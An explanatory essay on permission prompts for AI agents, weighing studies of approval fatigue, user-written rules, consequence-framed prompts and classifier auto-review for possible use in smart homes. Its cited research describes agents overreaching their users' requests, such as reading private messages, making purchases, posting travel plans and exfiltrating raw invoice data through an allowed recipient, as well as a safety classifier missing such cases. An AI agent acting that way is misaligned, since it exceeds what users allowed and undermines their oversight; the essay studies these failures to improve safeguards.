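If repeated prompts dull attention, showing fewer of them should improve it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a test of this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, calendar entries and an airport trip. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

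| How participants controlled the agent | Average number of prompts | Overreaching actions approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|
| They approved every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| A model screened the actions first | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| They set their own rules in advance | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, postponing the decision, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that came up. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already been careful.

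The second group is more relevant to permission tiers. The model removed eight harmless prompts and kept the prompts for all seven overreaching actions, so most of the remaining prompts deserved a refusal. Participants spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 in the first group, but were no stricter.

Eighteen prompts in about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit over months. People may well have welcomed some of the overreach. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight. Only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling, which could tell burglars that the house was empty.

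### Prompts that show the consequence

The wording of a prompt can make a large difference. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them malicious. In one scenario, the user lets an agent send summary totals to an auditor, but the agent tries to send an attachment built from the raw invoices. Because the auditor is an allowed recipient, the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the attachment came from.

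Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Also the exact details of the command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

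Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step only rearranged that information and may not have affected approvals, since the difference could be due to chance. An owner who sees one or two malicious requests a year also won't be as alert as the volunteers, for whom half the requests were malicious.

The approach would suit a home, where two actions that are acceptable separately can be dangerous together. An owner might approve opening the garage for a delivery at 14:00 and unlocking the door from the garage to the kitchen for a dog walker at 15:00. If the garage is still open, the second approval lets anyone walk in from the street. The prompt would show this risk if it read "Unlock the kitchen door? The garage has been open since 14:00" rather than just "Unlock the kitchen door?"

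At 33 seconds each, reading 20 detailed prompts a day would take the owner 11 minutes, which few people would put up with for long. Reading one a day would take about half a minute. The best argument for tiers may therefore be that they reduce the number of prompts enough for each to be detailed, rather than that they prevent prompt fatigue.

A prompt shouldn't include the agent's own argument for the action. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues surveyed about 200 people on which data an agent could share with outside tools. Some of the data was unnecessary for the task. Participants who believed that the agent needed this data allowed it to be shared 78 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for those who recognised that it was unnecessary. The researchers had already asked participants about privacy and warned them that the agent might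 collect too much.

The same study included a smart-home tool that only controlled lighting. Participants told the agent to always share the data in 42 percent of smart-home cases and 22 percent of financial ones. People may be relaxed about sharing data to control lamps, so the smart-home result is little evidence of how they would treat a lock.

Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) wanted to confirm an agent's work at some points during a task instead of only at the end, but not at every step. One said he would rather do the job himself than check every step. For the plumber's visit, one advance approval could cover both the heating and the unlocking, as long as anything outside that plan triggered a new prompt.

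### Turning the safeguard off

Many people turn prompts off instead of just ignoring them, so they lose the chance to notice a later one. Anthropic reports that 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62 percent of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which let an agent do nearly anything on a computer.

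Experience seems to encourage users to skip approval prompts. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. According to a summary of the study on a forum run by CFA UK, the share rises to over 40 percent among experienced users, who also interrupt the agent more often. They may have replaced approving each action with watching the agent and stepping in when needed, which works for code they can watch as it changes but not for an oven at home while its owner is at work.

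*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents that work on files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't give them enough information to judge the action. According to the paper, some users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. The reports don't show how often automatic approval goes wrong, because they leave out the sessions where it caused no problems.

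People also disable physical safeguards, as in the New York cases on machine guards. Removing a guard, like choosing "always allow", is a single decision that takes away protection for every later user. The person who makes that decision often isn't the one who gets hurt. For example, a parent may turn off the prompts about the water heater, and a child may later be scalded in the shower.

People are tempted to remove a safeguard that is often a nuisance and rarely needed. If a smoke alarm sounds whenever somebody makes toast, the household may take out the battery to stop the noise. A button that temporarily silences the alarm is easier to use and much safer than removing the battery, though the Nest Protect recall showed that it mustn't be too easy to trigger.

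Platforms could treat prompts the same way. An owner annoyed by repeated requests could choose "allow until tonight" instead of "always allow", and the permission would cover only that command on that device. Opting out of a spoken PIN could also expire. Custom firmware is harder to handle because the owner has replaced the program that would end the exception.

### Letting a classifier decide

Companies that make coding agents have responded to approval fatigue by taking most decisions away from the user. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can have a separate agent approve or deny actions that cross the boundary of its restricted workspace. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and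 found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

Claude Code's version uses a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe. It blocked 937 (89.0 percent) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that Anthropic showed to its testers. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so a second check by a person would have added very little, raising the total caught to 943 (89.6 percent). If the testers and the classifier made mistakes independently, the testers should have caught about 16 of those 116 commands.

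The classifier does worse on mistakes from real work. In its earlier article, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. When it missed a case, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Some of the 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so people catch some of these mistakes.

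A home platform couldn't copy this design unchanged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not what tools send back, because that could contain planted instructions. In a kitchen, it would evaluate a command to preheat the oven without the camera image showing a pizza box inside. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and unlocking a front door seems to qualify.

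### Twenty prompts a day or one

A simple calculation shows what tiering could achieve. Suppose an agent in a home asks for approval 20 times a day, and one request in 1,000 is harmful:

20 × 365 / 1,000 = 7.3 harmful requests a year

An owner who catches 90 percent of the bad actions misses about 0.7 a year, or one every 16 months, while one who catches 30 percent misses about 5.1 a year, or one every ten weeks. The platform could instead let the agent run 19 of the 20 daily actions unattended and request approval for only one.

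| Arrangement | Harmful requests that reach the owner | Share of those the owner catches | Harmful commands that run in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 prompts a day, attentive owner | All | 90% | 0.7 |
| 20 prompts a day, inattentive owner | All | 30% | 5.1 |
| One a day, attention recovers | All | 90% | 0.7 |
| One a day, attention doesn't recover | All | 30% | 5.1 |
| One a day, some commands in the wrong tier | 86% | 90% | 1.7 |
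| One a day, chosen at random | 5% | 90% | 7.0 |

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the harmful requests end up in the tier that needs approval. If the platform picked the daily prompt at random, the home would be worse off than with an inattentive owner who saw everything. But if tiering raises the owner's attention from 30 to 90 percent, it helps as long as more than a third of the harmful requests still reach the owner.

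The table's 86 percent figure comes from another part of Yan's work, in which a language model sorted agents' tools by their consequences. When Yan simulated a rule against each kind of action, the model let through 14 percent of the tools that the rule should have stopped. A platform that assigns tiers by hand could do better with locks and ovens, but it would still have trouble with smart plugs.

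The other assumption is that fewer prompts make people more attentive, but the evidence is weak. Anthropic's testers caught 17 percent of dangerous commands when fresh and 5 percent when not. At those rates, cutting the prompts would reduce missed harmful commands from 6.9 a year to 6.1, even with perfect tiers. Volunteers whose prompts showed the consequences caught 76 percent of unsafe requests, which would leave 1.8 a year. They would probably catch a smaller share if nearly every request were harmless.

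The rate of one harmful request in 1,000 is illustrative. Changing it scales every row by the same factor, so it affects how much protection a home needs but not which arrangement is best. The table also weights a lamp left on all night the same as an open front door. If a platform sorts commands well, most mistakes in the unattended tier will be minor, so the totals understate the benefit of tiering.

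### From programmers to households

Anthropic's testers were approving shell commands, and Yan's participants were approving emails and purchases, so neither result gives a detection rate for locks or ovens. Owners have some advantages, since they should see fewer prompts than a programmer and "unlock the front door" is easier to understand than a line of code. But Yan's participants also saw plain descriptions, and those asked to approve every action still let through 40 percent of the overreach.

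Owners also have disadvantages compared with programmers. A programmer is usually at the computer with the task in mind, while an owner may get a prompt about the door in a meeting or at a supermarket checkout. Programmers can often recover deleted work from a backup, but an owner who mistakenly approves unlocking the door may not recover what is stolen.

A platform could measure this in real homes by copying Anthropic's method. With the owner's agreement, it could occasionally send a fake request, such as to unlock the back door at three in the morning. If the owner approved it, the platform would explain the mistake without carrying out the request. If most people approved it, the platform would know not to rely on that prompt to protect a door. The tests might also keep owners alert, because they would know that they should refuse some requests. Too many tests would annoy them, so perhaps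 one every month or two would be enough.
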